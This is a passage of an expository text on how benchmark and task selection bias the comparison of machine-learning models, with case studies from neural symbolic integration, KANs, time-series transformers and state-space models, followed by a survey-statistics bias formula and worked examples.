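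The comparison left out forward problems because the generator had kept only those that SymPy, a free Python library for computer algebra, could solve. This was reasonable, since a test on those problems would favour SymPy, which would score 100%. SymPy solved only 30% of the backward problems. The transformer trained on all three kinds of problem scored 98.1% on backward problems and 89.1% on forward ones, so it would beat SymPy by 68 points on the backward test and lose by 11 on the forward test.

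Problems made by integration by parts might have been a more neutral choice, since making them requires no outside solver, and the questions average 18 tokens and the answers 26. Lample and Charton don't report how computer algebra systems score on these problems.

The results on differential equations were more mixed. The generator again started from the solution and worked back to the equation. Lample and Charton used *beam search*, which produces several candidate answers; the number of candidates is the *beam size*. They counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed a check.

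| Solver | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Transformer, beam size 1 | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Transformer, beam size 10 | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Transformer, beam size 50 | 97.0% | 81.0% |

Producing many candidate solutions is legitimate, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. But when limited to one answer per problem, the transformer did clearly worse than Mathematica on second-order equations, even though the generator produced only equations with the kind of solution the transformer had learned to write.

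### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within weeks in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019). He called it an impressive accomplishment but argued that the claim to outperform Mathematica needed heavy qualification.

Davis objected first to the long questions with short answers. The length of a nested function's derivative grows roughly with the square of the function's length. For example, the derivative of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) is a product of four cosines, which takes 17 tokens where the original took 5. With eight nested sines, 9 tokens become 51. Davis thought it understandable that Mathematica's developers had not prioritized enormous expressions that happen to have tiny integrals. This is his best point, because it affects every problem in the comparison.

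He also noted that nothing in the test required the solver to simplify the problem first. His example was

∫ [sin²(exp(exp(x))) + cos²(exp(exp(x)))] dx

which looks frightening, but the expression in brackets always equals 1, so the integral is just x. Backward generation cannot produce such a problem, and forward generation would do so only by an extraordinary accident. In any case, Lample and Charton had simplified their data before training, replacing cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1. Charton told Davis that the model did not simplify its input and could not have solved problems like this. Davis considered the fault easy to fix. The developers could run a simplifier first, or add an "uglifier" that turns simple training problems into complicated equivalents.

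*Special functions* have standard names but cannot be expressed using elementary functions. Mathematica can integrate log(1 − x)/x as a polylogarithm, for instance, but the transformer's training data contained no polylogarithms. Every test problem had an elementary answer, so this gap did not lower the transformer's score, while Mathematica had to search a larger space of possible solutions. Davis expected the effect to be small for integrals but much more serious for differential equations, whose solutions often involve special functions such as Bessel functions. He called the transformer's advantage there "entirely unfair".

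The test also left out functions that have no elementary integral. Changing one sign in the earlier example gives such a function, sin(x²) − 2x² cos(x²). Mathematica would return no answer or use a special function, but the transformer always outputs an expression, which here would have to be wrong. Davis argued that Mathematica would easily outperform the transformer on random complicated functions, most of which have no elementary integral, if a wrong answer counted as worse than none. This is true of the model on its own, but it is less of a problem in practice because a user can differentiate the answer and reject it if it doesn't match. As Davis points out, this check needs a powerful simplifier, which means conventional software.

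Davis also raised two possibilities that nobody had tested. The model might depend on the fixed order in which the differentiation program writes the factors of a derivative. And because every problem used only the variable *x*, the model almost certainly could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), which a good high-school student can do.

Davis proposed the narrower claim that the transformer outperforms Mathematica and Matlab on enormously complex functions of *x* whose integral is a much smaller elementary function, with no constants except the integers from −5 to 5. The limit on constants is slightly too strict, because the generator drew its constants from that range but simplification combined them into larger ones, such as the 14 in the arcsine example. Otherwise, his claim describes the evidence much better than the original abstract, in which Lample and Charton wrote that their results "outperform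 commercial Computer Algebra Systems such as Matlab or Mathematica".

However, they had disclosed much of the evidence against that sentence. They published the lengths of the questions and answers, stated that the comparison used only backward problems, and explained that outside software had to confirm the model's answers. They could have filled the gaps in simplification and special functions with more programming and training. As with Galactica, readers would have had to read the whole paper carefully, not just the abstract, to understand the result.

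### Training on one generator and testing on another

Lample and Charton also ran the experiment that best shows the effect of the generator. They trained four versions of the model on different combinations of the three kinds of problem and tested each version on all three. The table gives accuracy with a beam size of 1.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
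| Forward | 93.6% | 10.9% | 85.6% |
| Backward | 18.9% | 98.4% | 42.9% |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| All three | 89.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% |

The model trained on backward problems solved nearly all new backward problems but fewer than one in five forward ones. It failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x). Even with 50 candidate answers per problem, it solved only 27.5% of the forward test. A model trained on forward problems and tested on backward ones did even worse.

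Lample and Charton's explanation was that a model trained on backward problems learns that integration makes expressions shorter, which is false for forward problems. The by-parts column supports this, because the forward-trained model did well on those problems, which are about as short as forward ones.

This experiment also indicates that the test suited the model's training data more than its architecture. The architecture was the same in every row, and changing the training data alone moved the backward score from 10.9% to 98.4%. A separate result supports this. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf translation model on the backward data for two hours with default settings, and it solved 67.7% of the backward test problems. Maple had solved 67.4% of Lample and Charton's smaller sample. Two hours of training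 is unlikely to have produced a model as good as Maple at integration in general.

In an appendix, Lample and Charton argued that the low cross-generator scores came from how they had made the data, and that adding more varied data fixes the problem. The last row of the table supports this for these three generators, but it can't show how the model would do on problems that none of them produces.

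### Near-duplicates and small changes

Piotrowski and colleagues also checked how closely the test problems resembled the training problems. They replaced every number with the same placeholder, ignored plus and minus signs, and looked for test problems that then matched a training problem exactly. About 25% of the backward problems, 65% of the forward problems and 76% of the by-parts problems matched. The comparison with Mathematica used the backward set, where the overlap was smallest.

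The overlap cannot explain that result. Even if the transformer solved every backward problem that had a near-duplicate in training, it must also have solved about 98% of the others to reach 98.4% overall. The same calculation gives at least 87% for by-parts problems without a near-duplicate and 82% for forward ones. So the model had learned to solve new problems, provided they came from a generator used to make its training data.

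In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested performance just outside that range. They took the published model trained on all three kinds of problem and gave it slightly changed versions of problems it could already solve, simple functions with random coefficients from 1 to 100, sums of solved problems, and longer problems from the original generator.

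| Test | Top answer wrong | Ten best answers all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A solved problem multiplied by a number up to 100 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| A solved problem plus eˣ | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| The sum of two solved problems | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| The sum of four solved problems | 79.2% | 69.0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Problems built with 35 operators (training used at most 15) | 59.2% | 49.0% |

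The model integrated 26x⁴² correctly, but its top answer for 88x⁴² was 8x⁴³ (the correct answer is 88x⁴³/43). It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. People who can integrate two functions can integrate the sum by adding the results, so an examiner would have little reason to test them on it. The model's success on the separate functions, however, was weak evidence that it could integrate their sum.

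Many of the errors with coefficients come from arithmetic. The model made no mistakes on k₁x, where the coefficient is always divided by 2, or on k₁ ln(k₂x), where it only has to copy the coefficients into a template. It struggled when it had to divide one arbitrary number by another. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) avoids this arithmetic by having a small transformer choose each integration step and a conventional program carry it out. This system never failed on k₁ cos(k₂x), and it failed on 0.1% of multiples of solved problems. The paper's comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, whose failure rates are for coefficients up to 100, while the newer system was tested on coefficients up to 50. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the older model was brittle mainly because it had to write out the whole answer at once, and not because of a general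 limit on what transformers can do in integration.

Welleck and colleagues also searched automatically for short problems that the model got wrong. They soon found integrals that require special functions, such as the integral of 169 sin(4x)/x, which confirmed a gap that Davis had identified by argument alone.

### New generators and independent problems

Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, built a generator to produce problems that older ones miss. They worked backwards through Risch's algorithm to find functions that must have an elementary integral. The question and answer differed by fewer than 10 tokens in 86% of their problems, compared with 9% of backward problems, 29% of forward problems and 65% of by-parts problems. When they replaced the numbers with a placeholder, 97% of their problems were still unique.

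A year later, Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, gave an example of a blind spot that a table of lengths would not reveal. Suppose a backward generator draws the function 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x). Its derivative is

−1/(x log²(x)) − 2/(x log³(x))

Differentiation has raised each power of the logarithm by one, so no term has log(x) to the first power in its denominator. To get a term such as 1/(x log(x)), the original function would have to contain log(log(x)), and a random generator is unlikely to add that logarithm. A test made only of backward problems would therefore leave out a family of ordinary-looking integrals, however many problems it contained. The new generator adds those logarithms deliberately. Barket and colleagues also listed the limits of their earlier generator, which could not handle roots or nested functions.

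Problems that people have collected for other purposes make a more independent test. The developers of RUBI, a program that integrates by applying a long list of rules, compiled 72,000 problems, many of them from textbooks and papers. Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, keeps an internal suite of 47,745, built partly from users' bug reports and requests. In 8,174 of these, both the question and the answer are elementary. According to Barket and colleagues, the questions in that group have 2.6 operands (the parts that an operation combines) on average and the answers 6.5. An operand can be longer than a token, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Lample and Charton's, but the answers are longer than the questions on average, which is the reverse of the pattern in backward generation.

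Both collections are biased. The RUBI problems probably favor integrals that rules can solve, and the Maple suite probably favors integrals that Maple once had trouble with. They are still useful because nobody chose them to suit a neural network.

Barket's group has used the Maple suite in this way. Their models choose which of Maple's own integration methods to apply to get the simplest correct answer. An early version beat Maple's built-in procedure on held-out problems from the group's generators, but its performance dropped so much on the Maple suite that the researchers did not claim overall superiority. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025) describes a new version trained on problems from six generators. It chose the best method almost 90% of the time on 70,000 held-out problems. It also beat Maple's procedure on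 the Maple suite, and this result justifies the claim of superiority because the suite is independent of the generators.

Most of the field has not reached this standard. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) reviewed 76 studies in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* and found that symbolic integration still had no agreed community benchmark. They accept that researchers will keep training models on synthetic problems, because real collections are too small, but want testing on real problems to become a standard requirement. They also found very few attempts to replace computer algebra outright. Most researchers now use machine learning as Barket's group does, to make choices inside an exact program, where a bad choice can waste time or produce a clumsy formula but never a wrong answer.

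The survey gives little information about how well today's general-purpose language models solve integrals. The failures of a small transformer from 2019 don't indicate what current models can do, given that GPT-6 Astra can carry out research calculations in theoretical physics.

### Applying the check to another benchmark

An evaluator can run the same check on any benchmark whose problems come from a program. The first step is to find out how the program makes a problem and where the correct answer comes from, which papers usually describe in their data section. If the answer comes from an existing solver, the test excludes every problem that solver cannot solve. If the program starts from the answer and works back to the question, the test includes only problems whose answers the program can generate. It is also worth checking whether the model trained on problems from the same program.

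The next step is to list what the program cannot produce, or produces very rarely. One practical way to start is to take twenty problems from a textbook or a user forum and work out what the program would have had to draw to create each one. For backward generation, trying x³ sin(x) reveals the gap within minutes. Comparing the lengths of questions and answers with those in the textbook is also quick. The list should include small variations on problems that the model has solved, as well as problems with no solution if people will meet them in practice.

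The evaluator then tests all the competing solvers on problems from another source. A small sample can be enough. When Lample and Charton tested their backward-trained model on forward problems, its score fell by about 80 percentage points, which a sample of 50 problems would have revealed. If the only alternative source favours the rival, as forward generation does, the evaluator should still report both results, because together they show how much the ranking depends on the generator. If no other source exists, the evaluator should name the generator in the claim, much as Davis did.

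Problems from real applications need the same scrutiny. Shafiq and colleagues describe a case from cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a method for solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. The program must handle the variables in some order, and a bad order can make it far slower. For years, researchers used a public collection of problems, most from real applications, to train models to choose the order. In 2023 two groups noticed that, among the problems with three variables, one of the six possible orders was best far more often than the others. The models had partly learned to favour that order, and they did badly on a balanced test. Randomly swapping the variables' names removed the imbalance and produced more training data. Models trained on the enlarged collection did well on the balanced test.

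## Checking whether the tasks favour one architecture over another

The models that recalled equations and solved integrals got most of their advantage from their training data. A task can also suit an architecture, and a comparison on such tasks will make that architecture look better than it is, even if all the models train on the same examples. An evaluator can check for this by changing the tasks, or the conditions under which the models attempt them, and seeing whether the ranking holds. Researchers have done this for several well-known comparisons, and the original winner has usually lost some or all of its lead.

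### GLUE and pairs of texts

Most of GLUE's tasks require a model to relate two texts, which suits a transformer that reads both together. The alternative is to turn each text separately into a list of numbers and then compare the lists. Suppose the texts are "The band cancelled its Friday concert" and "The band played on Friday". The transformer can compare "cancelled" directly with "played", whereas a model that reads the texts separately must summarise the first without access to the second, and the summary may lose the cancellation.

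Dehghani and colleagues point out that joint reading of this kind often takes too much computation to use at scale. To find the closest matches among 1,000 texts, a joint reader must process 499,500 pairs. A separate reader processes each text once, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes little computation. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other equally plausible and practical tasks might have encouraged different designs, such as pretrained convolutional networks, which combine each word with its neighbours.

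The transformer may have beaten its rival on GLUE partly because it read the two texts in a pair together, while its rival read them separately. This is a conjecture, since the comparison was not rerun on other tasks. An evaluator could test it by making the transformer read the texts separately, or by giving its rival a layer of attention between them. If either change removed most of the gap, the gap would have reflected the benefit of joint reading more than a better grasp of language. Transformers have since done well on so many other kinds of task that GLUE's format can't explain their success in general, but it may have exaggerated their early lead.

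### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and formulas

A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is the plainest kind of neural network. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With two layers, it computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where training sets the weights W and the offsets b. As *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) explains, the shape of the function σ never changes. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs), which give every connection its own learned function φ of one variable and use the nodes only for addition:

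f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σⱼ φ₂ⱼ( Σᵢ φ₁ᵢⱼ(xᵢ) )

Each φ is mainly a *spline*, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that training can adjust piece by piece. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network is named after the theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable.

Many formulas already have this structure. To represent exp(sin x + y²), a KAN needs one curve shaped like sin x, one like y² and one like the exponential. A typical MLP has to approximate each curve with many straight segments. Liu and colleagues included such formulas among the tasks they used to introduce KANs.

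Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) repeated the comparison with equal budgets in *KAN or MLP*, which matters because splines add learned numbers and computation. By their formulas, a connection in a KAN with common settings (five intervals and cubic pieces) has 11 learned numbers and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one learned number and two operations for a connection in an MLP.

Yu and colleagues took eight formulas from the original KAN paper. With equal numbers of parameters, the KAN fitted seven of them better than the MLP did. With equal computation, the KAN won on two, lost on one and roughly tied on the rest. The MLP won on six of eight structured datasets (tables of numbers and categories), all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. Yu and colleagues recorded each model's best test score during training, which inflates both models' scores, but this probably doesn't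 explain such a consistent pattern.

Next they replaced the MLP's fixed functions with splines. The MLP then matched or beat the KAN on every formula and caught up on the two structured datasets where it had trailed, though splines barely helped it with images. The benefit came from the splines and not from where Liu and colleagues had put them, since it made no significant difference in the tests whether every connection had its own spline or only the inputs or outputs did. This counts against the objection that an MLP with splines is practically a KAN, although Yu and colleagues themselves show that a KAN layer can be rewritten as an ordinary layer with splines in front of the weights. Splines were also not new to MLPs, as *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out.

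The claim that KANs forget less when they learn one task after another also depended on the task. Liu and colleagues tested it on functions of a single variable, each shifted along the number line from the one before. Adjusting a spline in one region leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, so these tasks hardly interfere with each other. Yu and colleagues instead trained both networks on handwritten digits in three batches. After the last batch, the largest KAN recognised 95% of the digits from that batch and none from the first two. An MLP of the same size recognised 88%, 74% and 65% respectively.

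*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict the result on structured data. It compared the two designs on twelve structured datasets, and the KAN was more accurate on nine. For most tasks, both networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, which the paper described as maintaining "equivalent parameter complexity". By its own count, however, the KAN had roughly 16 times as many parameters on those tasks. *seqKAN* (2025) explains that equal layers are the wrong comparison because each KAN connection has so many more parameters that a KAN is worth using only if it needs considerably fewer and narrower layers.

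For one dataset, on employability, the MLP had 433 parameters and the KAN 7,012. Widening the MLP's hidden layers to about 78 units would have made the totals equal. Unlike the KAN, the MLP was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units (here a fifth) to prevent overfitting. This probably handicapped such a small network. The MLP was more accurate on two of the three datasets where the KAN had only four to five times as many parameters, though these tasks also differed in kind from the others.

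Toledo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the KAN's overall advantage, but they appear to have counted the five repeated runs on each dataset as separate evidence. Treating each dataset as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the average lead of 1.8 percentage points. Their study supports the claim that an untuned KAN is often more accurate than an untuned MLP with similar layers, though it uses much more computation. It doesn't show that a KAN makes better use of a given budget, which is what Yu and colleagues tested.

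### Transformers and time series

In time-series forecasting, a model predicts future measurements, such as hourly electricity use, from past ones. In *Informer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented a transformer for forecasts hundreds of steps ahead. They expected attention to help because it links any two points in time directly, while a recurrent network passes information through every point between them.

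The team collected the data for three of their five test cases themselves. This dataset, called ETT, records oil temperature and six measures of load at electrical transformers in two Chinese counties over two years. The same people therefore chose the problem, the architecture and most of the test. This was not improper, since most earlier methods had been designed to forecast 48 steps or fewer, and the team published the data for others to use.

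Informer also differed from older methods in producing the whole forecast in one pass, which has nothing to do with attention. A step-by-step method predicts the next hour, treats that prediction as data, and repeats, so errors accumulate. When Zhou and colleagues replaced only the one-pass method with step-by-step forecasting, the mean squared error rose from 0.198 to 0.392 at 480 steps but barely changed at 336 steps.

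Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noticed that in the papers introducing these transformers, the rivals of other types all forecast step by step. They therefore built the simplest one-pass method they could:

forecast = W × (the last L values)

Each predicted value is a weighted sum of past values, and W contains all the learned weights. One variant handles the trend separately, and another subtracts the last value before forecasting and adds it back afterwards. On nine datasets, these linear models generally had lower errors than Informer and its successors, often by 20% to 50%.

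The margin is partly due to choices that favoured the linear models. Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past values and the transformers only 96, because the transformers they tested did no better with more. They also calculated the improvement from whichever linear variant did best. The table uses results from their paper to compare the plain linear layer with two transformers when every model is given 96 past values. It shows the mean squared error (lower is better) on hourly ETT data and daily exchange rates.

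| Model | ETT, 96 steps | ETT, 720 steps | Exchange rates, 96 steps | Exchange rates, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.865 | 1.181 | 0.847 | 2.478 |
| Informer with linear layers in place of attention | 0.613 | 0.902 | 1.003 | 2.102 |
| One linear layer | 0.400 | 0.515 | 0.084 | 0.763 |
| FEDformer (a 2022 transformer) | 0.376 | 0.506 | 0.148 | 1.195 |

Informer still does badly, and its results mostly improve when linear layers replace its attention. This is strong evidence against attention in Informer. But FEDformer, which includes classical frequency analysis, slightly beats the plain linear layer on the ETT data, so the claim that linear models beat transformers "in all cases" depends on the longer input and the extra variants.

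In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the past values. This raised the linear model's error on the ETT data by 81% and FEDformer's by 73%, but Informer's by only 2%. Informer had hardly been using their order, which is important for forecasting.

These datasets suit linear models too. Zeng and colleagues suspected that long-range forecasting is feasible only for series with a clear trend and regular cycles, which a weighted sum can capture. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) confirmed that linear models learn periodic patterns well but generally struggle with non-periodic signals, or with several variables whose periods differ. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value gave lower errors than any of the transformers, so that dataset was hardly a test of forecasting skill.

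By 2025 the best forecasting models were pretrained on many datasets and applied to new series without further training. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models, nine of them pretrained this way, on 100 tasks from seven fields. The leading model, Amazon's Chronos-2, had 47% less error than a baseline that repeats the previous season's values. The best model trained separately for each task had 32% less, and the best statistical method had 21% less.

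Chronos-2 is a transformer, so the general claim that transformers are unsuited to time series no longer holds. But TiRex, a recurrent network, came second, statistically tied with the transformer TimesFM-2.5. Pretraining seems to matter more than the choice between a transformer and a recurrent network. The comparison did not include Zeng and colleagues' linear models, so their result still stands for the transformers and datasets they tested.

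The new benchmark needs the same scrutiny as Informer's. Most of its authors also worked on Chronos-2, and 46 of its 100 tasks supply covariates, meaning extra information such as prices or planned promotions. Chronos-2 is one of only two pretrained models in the comparison that can use them. On the 42 tasks where the covariates change over time, withholding them reduced Chronos-2's advantage over the baseline from 47% to 41%. Retail forecasters need such information, so the tasks are reasonable, but part of Chronos-2's lead comes from a feature that most competing models lack.

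Shchur and colleagues note that researchers later criticised the older collection of long-range datasets, which includes ETT, because it contained too many similar datasets and its evaluation was unrealistic. Researchers still use ETT, for example in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) and *OliO* (2026).

### Attention and fixed-size memory

A transformer stores a record of its whole input and can access any part of it, so its memory use grows with the input. A *state-space model* updates a fixed-size state as it processes the input, much as a recurrent network does, and discards the rest. This takes less memory and computation on long inputs, but it strictly limits how much of the input the model can copy.

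Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that limit in *Repeat After Me*. Storing a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D takes L × log₂ D bits. A model whose state holds fewer than L × log₂ D − 1 bits must fail to reproduce more than half of such strings. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold about 2,050 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

A small transformer can copy far longer strings by finding where the last few tokens it has written occur in the input, then writing the token that follows. This method fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the input. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that any run of five letters repeats is below 300²/26⁵, or 0.8%. Jelassi and colleagues' transformers apparently learned this method, since their accuracy fell when the input contained repeated runs of five or more tokens.

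In practice, the difference appeared long before the state was full. The best fixed-state model needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers did to learn to copy. In another test, pretrained models received a list of names and phone numbers and had to give one of the numbers. When the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba, a state-space model. However, Mamba was slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text.

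A small change to the task reversed part of this result. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short key in a string and output the tokens after it. When the key was given after the string, the models had to store the whole string, and the transformers did better. When the key was given first, a model could store the key and ignore text that did not match it. The fixed-state models then made no errors on strings much longer than those in training, and they beat two of the transformer variants, though not the best one.

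*Associative recall* is a similar task in which a model must complete a pair it has seen earlier in the text, such as a first name and surname. Older tests of this ability contained one question per input, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Designers of gated convolutions, a family of attention-free models, had used such tests while developing their architectures, which got perfect scores. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found that the same architectures were much worse than transformers at recall on real text. Their revised test has several questions per input, at varying distances, and a larger vocabulary, and gated convolutions also do worse than transformers on it.

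#### Long Range Arena

Google researchers created the Long Range Arena benchmark to compare efficient versions of the transformer, but it came to favour state-space models. Its six tasks have inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements. They include judging film reviews read one character at a time and tracing a path through a picture given as a single line of pixels. By convention, models start from random parameters and learn only from each task's labelled examples.

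This convention suits S4, an influential state-space model. At each step, S4 updates a state h from the input u and produces an output y:

hₙ = A hₙ₋₁ + B uₙ,  yₙ = C hₙ

In S4, an input from k steps ago affects the output in proportion to C Aᵏ B. If A were a single number equal to 0.9, an input from 1,000 steps ago would have practically no effect, while at 0.999 it would keep 37% of its effect. S4 starts training with a value of A that makes the effect fade slowly. A transformer has no comparable starting value and must learn from the labels alone which distant elements matter.

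The original transformer averaged 53.7% on the benchmark, and S4 averaged 86.1%. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts of the training inputs, without labels or outside data, and then trained it on the task as usual. It reached 86.2%. S4 gained much less from the same first step, reaching 86.8%. The transformer's gains persisted when training with and without that step used the same amount of computation.

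Part of the original gap came from a weak baseline. The transformer that reached 86.2% was larger than the original and encoded positions differently, and it scored 74.3% even without the extra preparation. But when Amos and colleagues gave a transformer of the original size the same preparation, it reached 81.3%. Long Range Arena had mostly measured how well each design learns from labels alone, though most readers took it to measure something else. S4 still has an advantage on extremely long inputs. With the same preparation, it scored 87.1% on a path-tracing task with 65,536 elements, which was too computationally demanding for the transformer.

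*Hybrids* combine the two mechanisms. Two transformers with added state-space layers, SPADE and MEGA, scored 87.4% and 88.2% on Long Range Arena. Arora and colleagues instead added a little attention to a convolutional model, only where it had to recall something. This closed 97.4% of the model's gap to a transformer in predicting text. Companies have since released large language models that mix attention with state-space layers, including AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H.

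### Diagnosing a design or ranking it

A copying test is a good diagnostic because it tests one mechanism and the proof explains the result. Jelassi and colleagues claim in their title only that transformers are "better than state space models at copying", and they acknowledge that copying is not a particularly realistic task. Using the result to rank the architectures also requires knowing how much copying matters in the intended use.

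Arora and colleagues measured something close to this for the Pile, a large collection of text. They counted a token as recall if it completed a word pair that had appeared earlier in the same passage but was uncommon in the training data. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap between transformers and attention-free models. The table shows the results for two models with about 360 million parameters, one of them RWKV, an attention-free design. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

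| Tokens | Transformer's perplexity | RWKV's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (6.4%) | 1.98 | 3.82 |
| All others (93.6%) | 10.62 | 10.51 |
| Overall | 9.44 | 9.79 |

RWKV was slightly better on most of the text and much worse on a small part of it. Someone building an assistant that answers questions about long contracts should give that small part more than 6.4% of the weight. Someone analysing DNA sequences too long for a transformer to process should care more about memory use. These two people could reasonably choose different models based on the same diagnostic finding.

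### Running a fairer comparison

Giving two architectures an equal budget of one resource does not make the comparison neutral. A KAN does about 12 times as much arithmetic per parameter as an MLP, so matching parameter counts favours the KAN. The evaluator should match at least two resources, including whichever will be scarce in use, and report both results. Pretraining and the effort spent choosing settings also count towards the budget. If settings such as the number of past values read can differ between models, each model should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the settings should be chosen on data separate from the test data.

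Supporters of each design can nominate the same number of tasks before anyone runs the models, and the evaluator can then report results for the two groups separately. The eight formulas in Yu and colleagues' study were in effect the KAN side's nominations. The KAN won on seven of these with equal parameter counts, but on only one of the eight structured datasets from elsewhere. Winning on a rival's tasks is much stronger evidence for a design than winning on tasks its own supporters chose. Both sides may still leave out tasks that neither design does well, so some tasks should come from a neutral list.

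If one component seems to explain an architecture's advantage, the evaluator can add it to the competing architecture, as Yu and colleagues did with splines, or remove it from the better-performing one, as Zeng and colleagues did with Informer's attention. If the competing architecture then performs as well, the component explains the advantage, and the rest of the new architecture may be unnecessary. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a component built for one design may need retuning to work in another.

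Anyone who understands why a design wins should be able to name a task on which it will lose, ideally before testing it. For example, Zeng and colleagues expected their linear layer to struggle when a series changes abruptly, so a benchmark could include such series. The experiment that moved the key shows why this kind of test is useful. If the fixed-state models had also failed when the key came first, limited memory could not have explained their failure when it came last.

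## Calculating how far the choice of tasks moves the result

An evaluator who suspects that a benchmark suits one model can often estimate how much difference that makes with simple arithmetic. The evaluator needs to know roughly which kinds of task the benchmark over-represents and how the model scores on each kind. If several methods already have results on a large collection of tasks, anyone can also rank the methods on subsets of those tasks and count how often the winner changes.

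### The bias formula

The formula for task selection bias comes from survey research. A poll's results are misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't in what the poll measures. The tasks in a benchmark correspond to the people who answer.

Suppose that the target range has N tasks, that the model would score yᵢ on task i, and that this task has a probability πᵢ of ending up in the benchmark. For a benchmark of fixed size, the expected score is an average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities:

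expected score = (π₁y₁ + … + π_N y_N) / (π₁ + … + π_N) = mean(πy) / mean(π)

The covariance of π and y measures how far they rise and fall together, and it equals mean(πy) − mean(π) × mean(y). Substituting this into the expected score and subtracting the true average, mean(y), leaves

bias = Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, gives the equivalent result for surveys in terms of the correlation ρ between π and y and their standard deviations:

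bias = ρ × σ_π × σ_y / mean(π)

The bias is zero if the model scores the same on every task, or if a task's chance of selection is uncorrelated with the model's score on it. Flores Cervantes points out that even a weak correlation can cause a large bias if the selection probabilities vary a lot. They vary enormously in benchmarking, where a few famous datasets are almost certain to be selected and most tasks people do at work have almost no chance.

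The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a related formula for the error in one particular sample:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ_y

Here f is the fraction of the whole population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample (1 or 0) and the value measured. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an example from US election polling. A self-selected sample of 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Donald Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than a random sample of about 400 who all answered truthfully. By Meng's formula, a correlation of only about 0.005 is enough to reduce accuracy this much. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) repeats Meng's point that more data from a biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

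For a benchmark of 100 tasks from a target range of 10,000, a correlation of 0.05 produces an error of half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks is 20 points, the error is 10 points. Four tasks drawn at random would be about as accurate as these 100.

### A benchmark weighted towards recall

An evaluator rarely knows the selection probability of each task, but can often estimate the share of each type. Suppose that recall tasks make up 20% of the target range and 80% of the benchmark, and that a model scores 70 on recall and 30 on everything else. Its benchmark score is

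0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

and its true average is

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38

The covariance formula gives the same bias of 24 points. If the range has 1,000 tasks and the benchmark 100, a recall task has a 0.4 chance of selection and any other task a 0.025 chance, with an average of 0.1. The covariance works out at 2.4, and 2.4 / 0.1 = 24. With only two types of task, there is a shortcut:

bias = (share of the benchmark − share of the range) × (difference in scores) = 0.6 × 40 = 24

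The table adds a new version of the model, which gains 20 points on recall and 2 on everything else, and a rival that is weaker at recall but better at the rest.

| | Recall tasks | Other tasks | Benchmark score | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 30 | 62 | 38 |
| New model | 90 | 32 | 78.4 | 43.6 |
| Gain from old to new | 20 | 2 | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| Rival | 50 | 40 | 48 | 42 |

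The new model appears to have improved by 16.4 points on the benchmark, almost three times its real improvement of 5.6 points. The old model also scores 14 points higher than the rival on the benchmark, although the rival is 4 points better over the target range.

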